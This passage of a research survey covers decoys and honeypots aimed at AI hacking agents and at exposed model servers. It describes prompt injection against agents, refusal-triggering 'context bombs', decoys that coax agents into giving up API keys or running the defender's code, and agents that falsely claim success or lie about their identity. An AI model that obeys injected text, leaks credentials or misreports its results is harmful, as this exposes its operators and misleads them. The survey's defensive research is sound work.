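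An attacker can instruct an agent to lie about which model it is. When Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a particular false name, the models did so in 92% of runs. The combined method's accuracy fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of using style alone fell only from 81% to 77%. The researchers suggest trusting a stated name only if they have style samples for that model, which raised the combined method's accuracy to 79%. But all three false names in the test belonged to models without samples. An attacker would defeat this rule by choosing the name of a model that has them.

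Harnesses leave different traces that a trap can use to identify them. One trap leaks three passwords and access tokens in different formats, because some harnesses mask certain formats before the model reads them. If the agent tries to log in with a shortened token, how it was shortened helps identify the harness. The trap also leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds to see when the harness times out, and records whether several requests arrive at once. These signs identified the correct harness in 92% of runs with four candidates. One of the four, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the model may have contributed to that result.

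A small deployment on the internet recorded real attack attempts, including one from an agent that said it was running DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness called DeepSeek Harness. Neither was in the experiments, so asking agents to name their model and harness can identify software the defender has never tested. However, the defender then has no samples to check the answer against.

### Why most alarms can be false

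Every visitor in those experiments was an agent, but almost none of the visitors to a public honeypot are. False alarms are therefore an even bigger problem there than in the live-server example. Suppose one session in 100,000 comes from an agent, and a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 0.1% of other visitors. Ten million sessions would include 100 from agents. The detector would catch 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

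In general, if p is the share of sessions that come from agents, s the share of agents caught and f the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are correct = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

The table keeps the same detector and changes only how common agents are.

| Sessions from agents | Correct alarms in 10 million sessions | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
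| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90% |

Catching more agents hardly raises the share of alarms that are correct. With one agent per 100,000 sessions and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, even a detector that caught every agent would be right in only 1% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%.

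Reworr and Volkov's planted instruction appears to be that specific. Even if none of the eight visitors who followed it was an agent, it would have caused only about one false alarm per million attempts. The data cannot show how many agents ignored it.

A second test can help if its errors differ from the first test's. In the example with 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, a second test that flagged 90% of those agents and 1% of the other visitors would leave 81 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Timing would not work as the second test if the false alarms came from scripts, which are as fast as agents. Placing the decoy inside a company's network can also help, because it gets far fewer visitors there than on the public internet, so a larger share of its alarms may be worth investigating.

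### Bait planted in advance

An owner can also try to divert attackers without identifying them first. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues' open-source tool, CHeaT, plants misleading text in places such as log files, service banners and the hidden comments of web pages. Some of this text hides real weaknesses. For example, the tool might add a false log entry recording an update that fixed every known vulnerability, or use hidden backspace characters to stop a model from reading a version number that people can still see.

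Other text acts as a decoy. The researchers gave PentestGPT a file server with many ordinary folders and one called private_docs, which contained 250 folders nested inside one another. In 20 trials, the agent consistently followed them to the bottom. The researchers also wrote three files that formed a loop, each giving the next as the location of the password. GPT-4o recognised the loop but read the files again to check for something it had missed. CHeaT's other techniques try to disable the agent or run code on the attacker's machine.

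Ayzenshteyn and colleagues tested three attack tools and report a 100% success rate in protecting 11 practice machines. They developed their techniques on GPT-4o and assumed that no human would step in if an agent got stuck. They counted a piece of false information as successful if it entered the agent's running notes, which does not by itself stop an attack.

Planted bait of this kind did much worse against newer models. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026; a different group from the developers of HoneyGPT) placed 13 items of bait, covering all six of CHeaT's tactics, in 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of real software flaws packaged as practice targets. PentestGPT attacked each application using four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, MiniMax M3 and GLM-5.3. The attacks succeeded in 29 of the 60 combinations of model and application without any defence, and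 in the same number with the bait in place.

The agents noticed the bait but did not pursue it. Six of the 13 items were unrelated to what the agents were investigating. The agents gave up on another five after one or two checks. The last two failed because the agents had already found a working route into the real application.

### Decoys added during the attack

AgentSnare, the system that Wang and colleagues propose, builds its decoy as the agent explores. The real application stays online and unchanged, but a program in front of it adds hints about a maintenance login over SSH. An agent that follows them enters an imitation machine:

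1. The agent asks for something that does not exist yet, such as a settings file.
2. A small language model writes the file. It receives the session so far, a record of everything already on the imitation machine, and a list of discoveries that could plausibly come next. A settings file may contain a database password, for example, but not an unrelated way to gain administrator rights.
3. Ordinary code checks that the new text fits the record and reveals no real secrets, then adds it.
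4. If the agent returns to the same file, the code answers from the record without using the model.

The model is Qwen3-4B, which the researchers fine-tuned on simulated attacks. At each step, a larger model wrote several possible decoys, and a simulated attacker reacted to each one. The researchers kept the decoy that most often led to further exploration. None of the CVE-Bench tasks were in the training data.

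For comparison, they placed two other decoys, Cowrie and HoneyLLMd, behind the same hints. HoneyLLMd is a recent honeypot by Fan and colleagues that uses a model to adapt its replies. Each attacker had three attempts per application, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt, and the researchers counted an application as exploited if any attempt succeeded.

| Defence | Tool calls spent on the decoy | Claims of success based on decoy evidence | Real targets exploited |
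|---|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | not applicable | 29 of 60 |
| 13 items planted in advance | not measured | not measured | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

No agent exploited a real application protected by AgentSnare, although the applications still had their flaws. The agents probably ran out of calls or stopped after counting an attack on the decoy as a success. About half of their calls did not go to the decoy, so an attacker that had more calls or checked each claimed success might do better. When Wang and colleagues used Rouxii, an attacker warned about honeypots, it based fewer of its claims on the decoy but still exploited no real target.

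A further experiment suggests that keeping a consistent record matters more than using a large model. The researchers tested several versions of the decoy against a different attacker, which exploited six of 15 applications when there was no defence. It exploited four when GPT-6 Luna wrote each reply without the record, and one when GPT-6 Luna had the record. When the small model had the record, the attacker exploited three applications before the model was fine-tuned and none afterwards. The numbers are small, so the difference between one and none could be chance.

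The small model also makes the decoy faster. The median response took about 160 milliseconds, even with 32 attackers at once, whereas the most reliable models in Malhotra's SSH honeypot took around three seconds.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

An agent that can still reach the real application may return to it at any time. Roh and colleagues instead move the attacker to a copy, an older idea that they adapt for language-model agents:

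1. Before any attack, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent reads the application's source code and lists up to ten places that an attacker is likely to target. A second agent designs fake pages, hints and honeytokens to suit the application. Neither agent knows which flaw the attacker will have to find.
2. Once the application is online, a router made of ordinary code watches each visitor. Input that looks like an attack, or a burst of requests for missing pages, makes the visitor a suspect.
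3. The router confirms a visitor as an attacker if they use a honeytoken, open a fake page or send an attack to one of the predicted places.
4. From then on, the router sends that visitor's requests to the shadow, an isolated copy of the application with its own storage and a fake secret.

The researchers compared three setups: no defence, this static plan, and an augmented version with more router rules and a live language-model responder, which can place new bait on the copy during the attack. They first tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 40 CVE-Bench tasks, which they had also used to develop the defence. They then tested ARTEX, running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on the same tasks and on 20 new ones. Each attacker had one scored run per task in each setup.

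| Attacker and tasks | No defence | Static plan | Static plan with live responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 compromised | 5 | 1 |
| ARTEX, the same 40 tasks | 20 compromised | 0 (31 valid runs) | 0 (39 valid runs) |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 compromised | 0 | 0 |

In 26 of the 51 valid runs with the static plan, ARTEX still found a working exploit but used it on the copy. The owner can then study a complete attack without losing the real application.

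Static bait failed in the AgentSnare experiment but worked here, largely because of the router. Bait beside a reachable target has to hold the agent's attention for the whole attack, while the router needs only one revealing request. The router confirmed ARTEX after a median of five or six requests, in less than half a minute.

Of the 51 confirmations, 28 came from an attack on one of the predicted places, without the agent having to take any bait, and 23 came from a fake page or other decoy. Roh and colleagues did not compare their design with simply blocking the same visitors or with an ordinary web application firewall, which filters out malicious requests. Their results therefore do not show how much of the protection came from deception.

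The static plan also did about as well as the live responder in this experiment. With Claude Opus 4.8, compromises fell from five to one when the responder was added, but the drop was not statistically significant and the extra router rules could explain it. With ARTEX, there were no compromises in either version. The responder starts only when the attacker is already on the copy, so it has little chance to protect the real application. ARTEX reported fake secrets in 17 of 51 comparable runs with the responder and ten without it, but that difference could also be due to chance. Planning cost a median of $2.00 to $2.40 per application, while the responder added about $1.80 to $1.90 per attack. On this evidence, an owner who mainly wants protection has little reason to pay for the responder.

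Across both versions of the defence, ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of 110 valid runs. In five of those runs, it also reported another item as a decoy. In one run, it identified an administrator's password as fake because the login failed, then reported a secret key from the same file as real. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted no planted secrets in its 80 runs against the defence.

*Hacking the Hackers* (2026), a report by the security company Horizon3.ai, makes the broader claim that deception still works on AI attackers. It is based on a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton, who compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human professionals. According to Roh and colleagues, the study found that agents keep acting on traps they say they have recognised. That finding came from questionnaires, so it is weaker evidence of how agents behave during an attack than the ARTEX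 runs are.

Routing would be harder on the open internet. In the experiments, each attacker had its own connection point, so the router could always group that attacker's requests. A real attacker could change address and appear as a new visitor. The router could also send a customer to the copy by mistake, and it would never move them back. In 117 runs, it never confirmed a harmless web crawler as an attacker, but the crawler only followed links, and the result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of 3%, which would be too high for a busy website.

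### Decoy credentials and automatic revocation

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested ordinary fake credentials without hidden instructions. The target was a mock records service with a debugging page that leaked a real access key. In a first trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a fake key. The attacker, a local model with 9.7 billion parameters, ignored them in both sessions that had decoys. It read the real key and exported the records in six requests. Two sessions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an agent with a working route has no need to explore.

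Ghifiardi then put the fake key where the real one had been. In a larger experiment, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model attacked three versions of the service, 20 times each.

| Debugging page | Records exported | Attacker's access revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Offers a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The fake key prevented no more thefts than removing the page did, but it almost always exposed the attacker, and the service then automatically blocked that client for 15 minutes. Ghifiardi concludes that the protection came from removing the weakness, and that deception served to detect attackers. The experiment could hardly have shown deception adding protection, because removing the only planted weakness left nothing for it to prevent. Decoys are more likely to add protection where the owner has not found the flaw,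 as in the experiments by Roh and colleagues.

Automatic blocking can be fast. In a separate test on Google Cloud, an attacker with a valid access token tried to log in to a decoy. The service refused the attacker's next export within 303 milliseconds after that login began, while another client completed all 100 of its requests. But blocking one agent does not stop the others in a group. When several agents attacked together, the service blocked three of them 39 to 59 seconds after showing them the fake key, and the others kept their access.

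In another group test, a legitimate agent used a decoy key and lost its access. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it visited the debugging page and chose the key that appeared to have leaked. Decoys may therefore cause more false alarms when some legitimate users are language models. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and responding with a short block that affects only one client and that the owner can easily reverse.

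## Decoys that disable or counterattack the agent

Ghifiardi's service changed only the defender's own system when it revoked an agent's access. Other decoys act on the agent itself by making it stop, getting it to reveal a secret, or running the defender's code on the attacker's machine. Running code there means breaking into somebody else's computer, which may be illegal even for the victim of an attack.

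Defenders want to stop agents because detection alone leaves them little time. According to *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), the best models in an earlier test by the security company Tracebit took a critical action in a cloud account within 14 minutes on average. Decoys gave defenders about eight minutes' warning.

### Trapping the agent

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presented Mantis, a program that uses prompt injection for defence. Mantis places easily exploited services, such as a file server that lets anyone in, next to the real ones. It sends the injected text only after the agent has broken into a decoy. By then the visitor is almost certainly hostile, and the researchers found that an agent was easier to steer once it seemed to be making progress. The text doesn't show up on a human visitor's screen.

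In its passive mode, Mantis directs the agent into a tarpit, a file server with endlessly nested folders. Mantis generates each level when the agent opens it. It can also list thousands of folders at once, which fills the model's context window and raises the attacker's costs.

Pasquini and colleagues tested the tarpit with three attack tools, running GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on three practice machines. Without a defence, the agents broke into the machines in 134 of 150 runs. With the tarpit, they broke in in only five runs, and in 143 they were still in the trap when they reached the 30-round limit. The machines were rated "very easy", which made the test harder for Mantis, because an agent that quickly finds a real weakness has less time to find the decoy.

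No agent turned back once it was inside. That may no longer hold, since the newer agents in the AgentSnare experiment often stopped pursuing planted bait after one or two checks. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about Mantis can tell the agent to avoid its decoys or filter out its standard phrases.

Heckel's Cambridge dissertation, *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), tested messages placed in the greeting line of an SSH server, where an attacker's network scan would pick them up. Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o each attacked three times per message. A message telling the agent to stop worked in one of nine runs, and in none when the agent's instructions warned that scan results might contain injected text.

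A message that gave the agent a command to run worked in all nine runs without the warning and in six of nine with it. All three failures were with GPT-4o. The agents ignored objections to the attack but followed text that seemed to help with it, so Heckel recommended getting the agent to run something harmful to itself. The dissertation advised against relying on a model's safeguards, because an attacker can remove them from an open-weight model.

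### Triggering a refusal

Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud accounts, uses models' safeguards to stop attacking agents. Its *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a short text that mentions a subject the model or its provider refuses to handle. Tracebit stores the text as the value of a decoy secret. When an agent reads it, the model refuses to continue or the provider blocks the session, and the owner gets an alert. The subject is usually unrelated to hacking, because an agent that reads the decoy has already shown it is willing to hack. References to dangerous biology worked on the American models, and politically sensitive topics worked on Chinese models served by Chinese providers.

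The test used an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. Five models started with a low-privileged login: the American models Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Chinese models DeepSeek 4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2. The results cover 152 runs.

| Outcome | Clean account | Account with the decoy text |
|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one attack path | 91% | 15% |
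| Gained full administrator rights | 57% | 5% |
| Gained those rights and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |

Opus 4.8 gained administrator rights in 93% of clean runs and in none of the runs with the text. Kimi K2.6 was the least affected, but the share of its runs that completed any path fell from 80% to 22%.

These effects are large, but they come from a vendor testing a feature that it has since added to its product. The clean account contained no decoys, so the test did not compare the text with an ordinary decoy secret. That probably matters little, because almost every agent in a later Tracebit test succeeded despite ordinary decoys. A more serious limitation is that Tracebit did not test OpenAI's models, Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, or models stripped of their safeguards, which a determined attacker would have good reason to use.

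The texts also need careful tuning. A text that triggers a refusal in a short prompt usually fails during an attack, when the model has already read tens of thousands of tokens of other material. Tracebit discarded most of its candidate texts for this reason.

A text that stops an attacker's model can stop the owner's model too. Tracebit suggests using texts aimed at models that the owner doesn't use, but this leaves the owner less protected against an attacker who uses the same model as the owner.

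In October, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) extended the name "context bomb" to nine kinds of misleading documents and services. One is a fake security report that labels the real targets as decoys, and another is a series of encrypted files that the agent spends time trying to crack. This second test excluded runs that ended in a refusal, so it measured the effect of deception rather than of the model's safeguards.

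Agents achieved at least one of the attacker's objectives in 70 of 71 runs without the new techniques and in 13 of 70 with all nine in place. Across four models, the fake report alone reduced successful runs from 39 of 40 to two of 40. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model at the time, still succeeded in eight of its ten runs against all nine techniques, but it took 81 minutes per run instead of nine, and its average model bill rose from $5.55 to $21.77.

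The two tests had different results for stronger attackers. In July, the most capable agents were affected the most, probably because their developers had given them strict safeguards. In October, the most capable agent was the hardest to mislead, and Tracebit says it has found this more generally. As models improve, decoys that rely on deception may therefore become less effective, while those that trigger a refusal may not.

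### Getting the agent to reveal a secret

An attacker who rents a model needs an API key, a password that lets a program use the provider's service and charges the attacker's account. Some harnesses keep the key where the model's own commands can read it. Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, present a web decoy that tries to get the agent to send it:

1. AgentTrap adds addresses to a website that ordinary visitors have no reason to open but that an automated scan will find.
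2. When an agent opens one, a language model writes replies that fit the real application and the conversation so far.
3. If the agent keeps probing, the replies give stronger hints of a weakness.
4. Once the agent's behaviour shows that it is pursuing the false lead, the decoy asks for an API key as if the attack required one. The agent may then look for a key on its own machine and submit it.

The test website also had a real flaw that let visitors read its database. Wang and colleagues ran eight attack tools three times with each of two models, for a total of 48 runs per defence. For comparison, they also tested a fixed fake reply and a version that always asked for the key after three interactions.

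| Defence | Real application exploited | API key captured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 of 48 | not applicable |
| Fixed fake reply | 44 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Key requested after three interactions | 43 of 48 | 5 of 48 |
| AgentTrap | 38 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

AgentTrap did best on both measures, but the agents still compromised the real application in most runs. All nine keys came from two tools, CAI (five keys in six runs) and PentestAgent (four in six). The other six tools yielded none in 36 runs, so the overall capture rate of 19% is a poor estimate for any particular tool. CAI and PentestAgent also account for six of the eight attacks that AgentTrap prevented.

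Both tools ran on DeepSeek models. They revealed a key in all six runs with V4-Flash, the smaller model, and in three of six with V4-Pro. CAI's instructions tell the model to check replies for malicious content, but the model still treated the request as part of the attack. Revealing a key did not always end the attack. With V4-Pro, PentestAgent revealed its key in one of three runs but exploited the real application in all three.

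In the session records, AIDA, Claude Code and PentestGPT ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused it. Wang and colleagues attribute the refusals to the models rather than the tools. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly because none of the three tools ran with a DeepSeek model.

Strix resisted because its harness runs the attack tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment that cannot reach the process holding the key. The model could not have sent the key even if the decoy had fully deceived it.

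The paper does not explain why the two remaining tools, pentest-ai and PentAGI, kept their keys. They ran on the same DeepSeek models as CAI and PentestAgent, so the model alone can't account for the difference.

### Running code on the attacker's machine

Mantis also has an active mode, in which the injected text leads the agent to open a connection that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Across both modes, Mantis succeeded in about 95% of runs, and the attackers broke into their targets in fewer than 3%. The commands that Heckel's agents obeyed could serve the same purpose.

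Both methods depend on the agent following an injected instruction, and by 2026 it had become much harder to make an agent do this. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks like the one in Mantis mostly fail against modern models, which reliably recognise the injected text.

Their alternative, agent-phishing, contains no instruction to the agent. The decoy offers something valuable, such as encrypted passwords, that the agent can use only by downloading and running a program. The program performs its stated function, so the agent finds nothing suspicious when it inspects the file. But running it also lets the defender execute code on the machine where the agent works.

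Pasquini and colleagues tested three such decoys against six models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model the instructions and tools of ten attack programs, for 180 runs. The defender's code eventually ran in 176 of them, compromising every agent that began the task. In the other four, the model refused at the outset to carry out a penetration test.

The decoy was the only target in these runs, so the result does not show how often an agent would choose it over a real service beside it. The researchers also rebuilt the attack programs in a common framework instead of running the originals. They used the technique to create BlackSea, an open-source defence system, but the 176 successes come from tests of the technique, not of BlackSea in use.

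The security company NebuSec tested the idea on ARTEX, the framework that criminals and spies had adopted. The Japanese technology news site @IT describes NebuSec's report on ArtexPot, a set of decoys that imitate company systems and code repositories. Some decoys exploit flaws in the tools that ARTEX uses to collect files. Others contain files that run code when a program loads them. A third kind gives the agent a good reason to run code that it recognizes as potentially dangerous.

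NebuSec tested six of these decoys against ARTEX in 36 trials. In 33 of them, it gained full administrator rights inside the container, the isolated environment where ARTEX runs. The fastest took 27 seconds. It succeeded in all 18 trials with a DeepSeek model and in 15 of 18 with GPT-5.6 Sol. A seventh decoy, tested separately, worked in all eight attempts.

Direct prompt injection failed in all eight trials. This fits the finding by Pasquini and colleagues, although eight failures would not be surprising even if the method worked one time in five. Command injection, in which part of the decoy's text is meant to be executed as a command, failed in all 17 trials.

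ARTEX's design made the attacks more damaging. Its parallel workers, its control program and the commands that the model writes all run in one container, with full administrator rights and unrestricted internet access. The container also holds the model's API key and the database password. Workers do not share warnings while running, so in some cases one worker recorded that a file was dangerous and another then opened it. ARTEX also sometimes reported the break-in on its own system as a weakness in the target.

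There is some evidence that the decoys also work outside the laboratory, though with less effect than in the trials. NebuSec put ArtexPot on its public website on 15 November 2026, and on 30 November it recorded visits from ARTEX and an unidentified attack framework. It confirmed five remote-control sessions, two from ARTEX and three from the other framework. These sessions had only ordinary user rights, and NebuSec could not confirm access to the computers outside the agents' working environments.

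### How well the methods withstand hardened agents

Refusal-triggering text will probably keep working longest against attackers who rent a model with strong safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be properly fixed (Help Net Security, *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*). Getting a model to refuse is also easier than getting it to obey, because it can refuse without trusting the text.

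An attacker can avoid the refusal by choosing a different model. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model, or running it without the provider's filter, could also stop the text from working. A harness could also discard the last reply after a refusal and retry without it. No published test shows how well refusal-triggering text would work against these changes, so an owner should treat it as a supplement to the alert, not a barrier.

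Stealing an API key is probably the least durable method. The harness needs the key to call the model, but the commands the model runs almost never need it. A developer can run those commands separately from the harness, as Strix already does, so that even a convincing decoy has no key to capture.

Bait that gets an agent to run code will be harder to defend against, because an agent that refuses to open files or use what it finds will also miss real weaknesses. The frontier models that Pasquini and colleagues tested inspected the program and ran it anyway. In their work on shibboleth traps, however, they consider BlackSea and the active mode of Mantis unsuitable for general use, because both can count as hacking back.

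Attackers can limit the damage without making the model better at recognising bait. NebuSec recommends giving each task a disposable sandbox that contains no secrets, has restricted internet access and runs without administrator rights. The defender's code could still run there, but it would have access to little of value and would be deleted with the sandbox.

Few attack tools had this protection in 2026. In the security review that produced BlackSea, Pasquini and colleagues examined 12 tools and could reach the operator's own machine through ten, three of which had no sandbox. They found no reliable way out of the sandbox in the other two, Strix and Artemis. These protections require only ordinary engineering, so a single update could lower the high success rates against tools such as ARTEX.

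## Decoys that imitate or protect LLM services

Some attackers avoid paying for the model their attack agents need by using a model server that its owner has left open to the internet, a practice known as LLMjacking. Decoys that imitate these servers record who finds them and what the visitors ask the model to do. Other traps are placed inside a real LLM application, such as a company's chatbot. These are harder to design because most people who encounter them are honest users.

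### Why attackers look for model servers

Free computing is the simplest reason to hijack an exposed model server. An attacker who uses somebody else's server also stays anonymous and has no account that a provider could close, as Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) explains. The attacker may then use the stolen model for further attacks. On 12 June, Sysdig (2026) observed an attacker using the model on an exposed Ollama server to direct an automated hacking tool. Sysdig saw the tool only in testing, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes an attacker who used an exposed server to direct Strix, an attack tool, at a live French shopping website, with instructions to continue for more than 2,000 steps without asking permission.

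Attackers also sell the access they gain. Many companies run a gateway, a program that forwards requests to several paid providers and holds the keys for all of them, so an open gateway exposes every account behind it. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* (2026) describes an operation that the security company Pillar Security discovered with decoys. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. One group scanned for open services, a second tested them, and a marketplace sold access to more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price.

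A third attraction for attackers is the data and tools a model can reach. An MCP server may let a model read files, query a database or run commands, and an attacker who finds it open can use those tools directly. By the end of January, searches for MCP servers made up 60% of the attack traffic that Pillar Security recorded.

The security company SentinelLabs and the scanning company Censys counted 175,000 public Ollama servers in 130 countries, about half of them able to use tools, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). Elzer and colleagues found nearly 20,000 through a search engine and cite another count of 152,137, which is a running total over 362 days and so includes servers that were online only briefly.

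Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026), in *InferD*, attribute much of this exposure to software that assumes a trusted network. Ollama accepts only local connections by default, but the documented setup for multiple users opens it to every network without a password. Owners have to add protection themselves, and many don't.

### What the decoy has to imitate

Most visitors start by requesting the list of models to see whether the server is worth using. They may then ask a question with a known answer. The security company GreyNoise recorded more than 91,000 attack sessions on its decoys between October 2025 and January 2026. In one campaign, two addresses sent tens of thousands of requests with simple questions, such as how many states the US has, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are going after top LLM services by cracking misconfigured proxies* (2026). GreyNoise's Bob Rudis said in IT Brew's *Cyberattackers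 taking inventory of exposed LLMs* (2026) that the reply confirms a model is present and helps distinguish one model from another.

The chat endpoint, the address that accepts prompts, must return replies in the exact format client programs expect. Many clients request streaming, in which the server sends the reply in small pieces as the model writes it. A decoy that returns a long answer all at once, or within a few milliseconds, doesn't behave like a model. Downloading a new model should take minutes, and the model should then appear in the decoy's list of models.

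Using a tool server takes more steps. An MCP client opens a session, may need authorisation, requests the list of tools and then calls one with specific arguments. The decoy can imitate all the messages in this exchange, but not the effect of a real tool call, such as a changed file or a request to another website.

### Answering without a model

Neither Ollure, the Ollama decoy by Elzer and colleagues, nor InferD runs a model. Hammouchi and Lenzini explain that a real model would cost money, respond at varying speeds, produce replies that are hard to reproduce for analysis, and give attackers a live model to manipulate. If the model were capable, LLMjackers could also use it for their own tasks.

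Ollure comes in two versions. The low-interaction version shows a fixed list of models and returns the same reply to every prompt. If a visitor tries to delete a model, the decoy reports success but leaves the list unchanged. The medium-interaction version keeps a separate list for each visitor and updates it when they add or remove a model. It also uses the stored answers and simple arithmetic described earlier, and can repeat a word or phrase on request.

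Elzer and colleagues based the delays on a real Ollama server, calling each function ten times:

- A prompt takes about 0.3 seconds to start and another 2.1 to 2.9 seconds to answer.
- If the visitor switches to a model that is not in memory, the decoy waits a further 52 to 54 seconds.
- Downloading a new model takes longer the larger it is. A model with eight billion parameters takes 512 seconds.

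InferD imitates much more software, but in less depth. It covers 14 services, nine of which are programs that companies run themselves, such as Ollama, the gateway LiteLLM and the programming environment Jupyter. The other five include an MCP server and the hosted services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. InferD answers each type of request from a fixed pool of replies, with 40 to 60 for chat endpoints and 15 to 20 for model lists. It varies details such as token counts so that two replies are rarely identical. It records the arguments of a tool call but never carries out the call.

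Because InferD never needs to contact anyone, Hammouchi and Lenzini run all its services under one user account and use a firewall rule in the operating system's kernel to drop every new outgoing connection from that account. With this rule in place, a bug in one of the imitations can't turn the decoy into a relay for attacks, which is also part of their ethical case for it. However, an intruder who broke out of the account and gained administrator rights could remove the rule.

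The same container setup can also make the log useless for identifying sources. With the usual network settings, the software that runs containers can replace every visitor's address with its own internal one, and the log still looks complete. InferD avoids this by using the host machine's network directly.

Neither design can pass a test that requires a model. Elzer and colleagues recorded 1,536 requests to reverse a string of characters, and the string was different in nearly all of them. Ollure's published rules cover arithmetic and repetition but not reversal, and no dictionary could contain all those strings in advance. A visitor who checked the answer could have recognised the decoy with one request. InferD is easier to recognise by its speed, because it has no realistic delays for generating text. Hammouchi and Lenzini acknowledge both problems and add that a patient visitor could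 notice repeated replies and estimate the size of the pool they come from.

Blocking egress can also reveal a decoy. In the other campaign that GreyNoise observed, attackers tried to make servers connect to an address they controlled, then watched for the connection. Ollure received similar requests. Neither a decoy that blocks egress nor a real server with the flaw fixed would make the connection, so a missing connection is weaker evidence of a decoy than a wrong answer to a simple question.

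### What these decoys recorded

| Decoy | Deployment | Requests | Source addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollure, four copies | 84 days, June to September 2026 | 290,887 | 2,793 |
| InferD, one server | Eight weeks, May to July 2026 | 24,192 | 2,342 |
| Symantec's decoy | Until October 2026 | Over 127,000 | Tens of thousands |

Most of this traffic was reconnaissance. About 79% of requests to Ollure were for model or version information, and 71% of InferD's visitors sent only one request.

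Request counts are a poor measure of a decoy's realism, as the two versions of Ollure show. The simpler version received 203,303 requests and the more realistic one 87,584, but they attracted almost the same number of addresses (1,799 and 1,859). A few very persistent visitors account for much of the gap, including one address that sent 63,690 requests to a single copy of the simpler version. Visitors returned to the realistic version in 69% of cases and to the simpler one in 63%, a difference too small to show that the added realism kept attackers interested.

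The rarer requests are more informative. Some visitors to Ollure entered a file path in place of a model name, hoping to read cloud passwords or SSH keys. Others tried to create a model under a familiar name with altered instructions. In 27 requests, those instructions contained a message asking for a Bitcoin donation. One altered model, Drakonchik, was supposed to tell users that it had a soul and recruit students for a research group.

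Visitors also made 501 requests to download "abliterated" models, whose weights have been changed to stop them refusing prompts. Yet only 19 prompts in the whole dataset asked for harmful content, such as drug recipes. Most visitors were apparently still checking what they could use. Elzer and colleagues saw nobody use the decoy to attack third parties, possibly because Ollure could not provide the model that such an attack needs.

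InferD's most important recording came from three addresses, which sent 601 requests to its imitation of LiteLLM. The requests used a feature that tests the connection to a tool. On a vulnerable server, this feature starts any program specified in the request, which in this case was a Python script that steals credentials. The script would have searched by name for about 80 settings that often contain passwords or keys, then looked for cloud accounts and password stores that the server could access. It would have returned the results in the description of a fake tool, as part of an ordinary MCP reply, so a company that monitors only for suspicious outgoing connections would miss the theft.

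A second version arrived three days after the first and could also search Microsoft's Azure cloud and Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. Somebody was evidently still developing the tool. A fixed reply was enough to capture the program because the attacker sent all of it in the first request.

InferD was less successful with attackers who proceed step by step, and recorded no sustained sessions of tool calls. Nobody used its planted keys either, but Hammouchi and Lenzini had not yet left any where thieves would find them. They note that a capable agent could test the decoy, notice that it doesn't reason, and leave. They describe the deployment as a check that the system works and draw no conclusions from it about attacks on the internet as a whole.

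### Receiving the attacker's instructions

Unlike other honeypots, a decoy that takes the place of the model lets its owner read the attacker's plan. When an attacker connects a harness to the fake model, the harness sends its instructions, tool definitions and the session so far with each request. The owner of an ordinary decoy has to infer the plan from the commands that arrive.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec captured such a plan in the summer of 2026 and published its analysis on 21 October. The request contained about 74 tool definitions, including tools for scanning the internet, exploiting common web software, copying databases and controlling a botnet. In a mode that the attackers called "Skynet", the model was to keep finding and infecting targets for up to 100,000 steps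 without asking a human.

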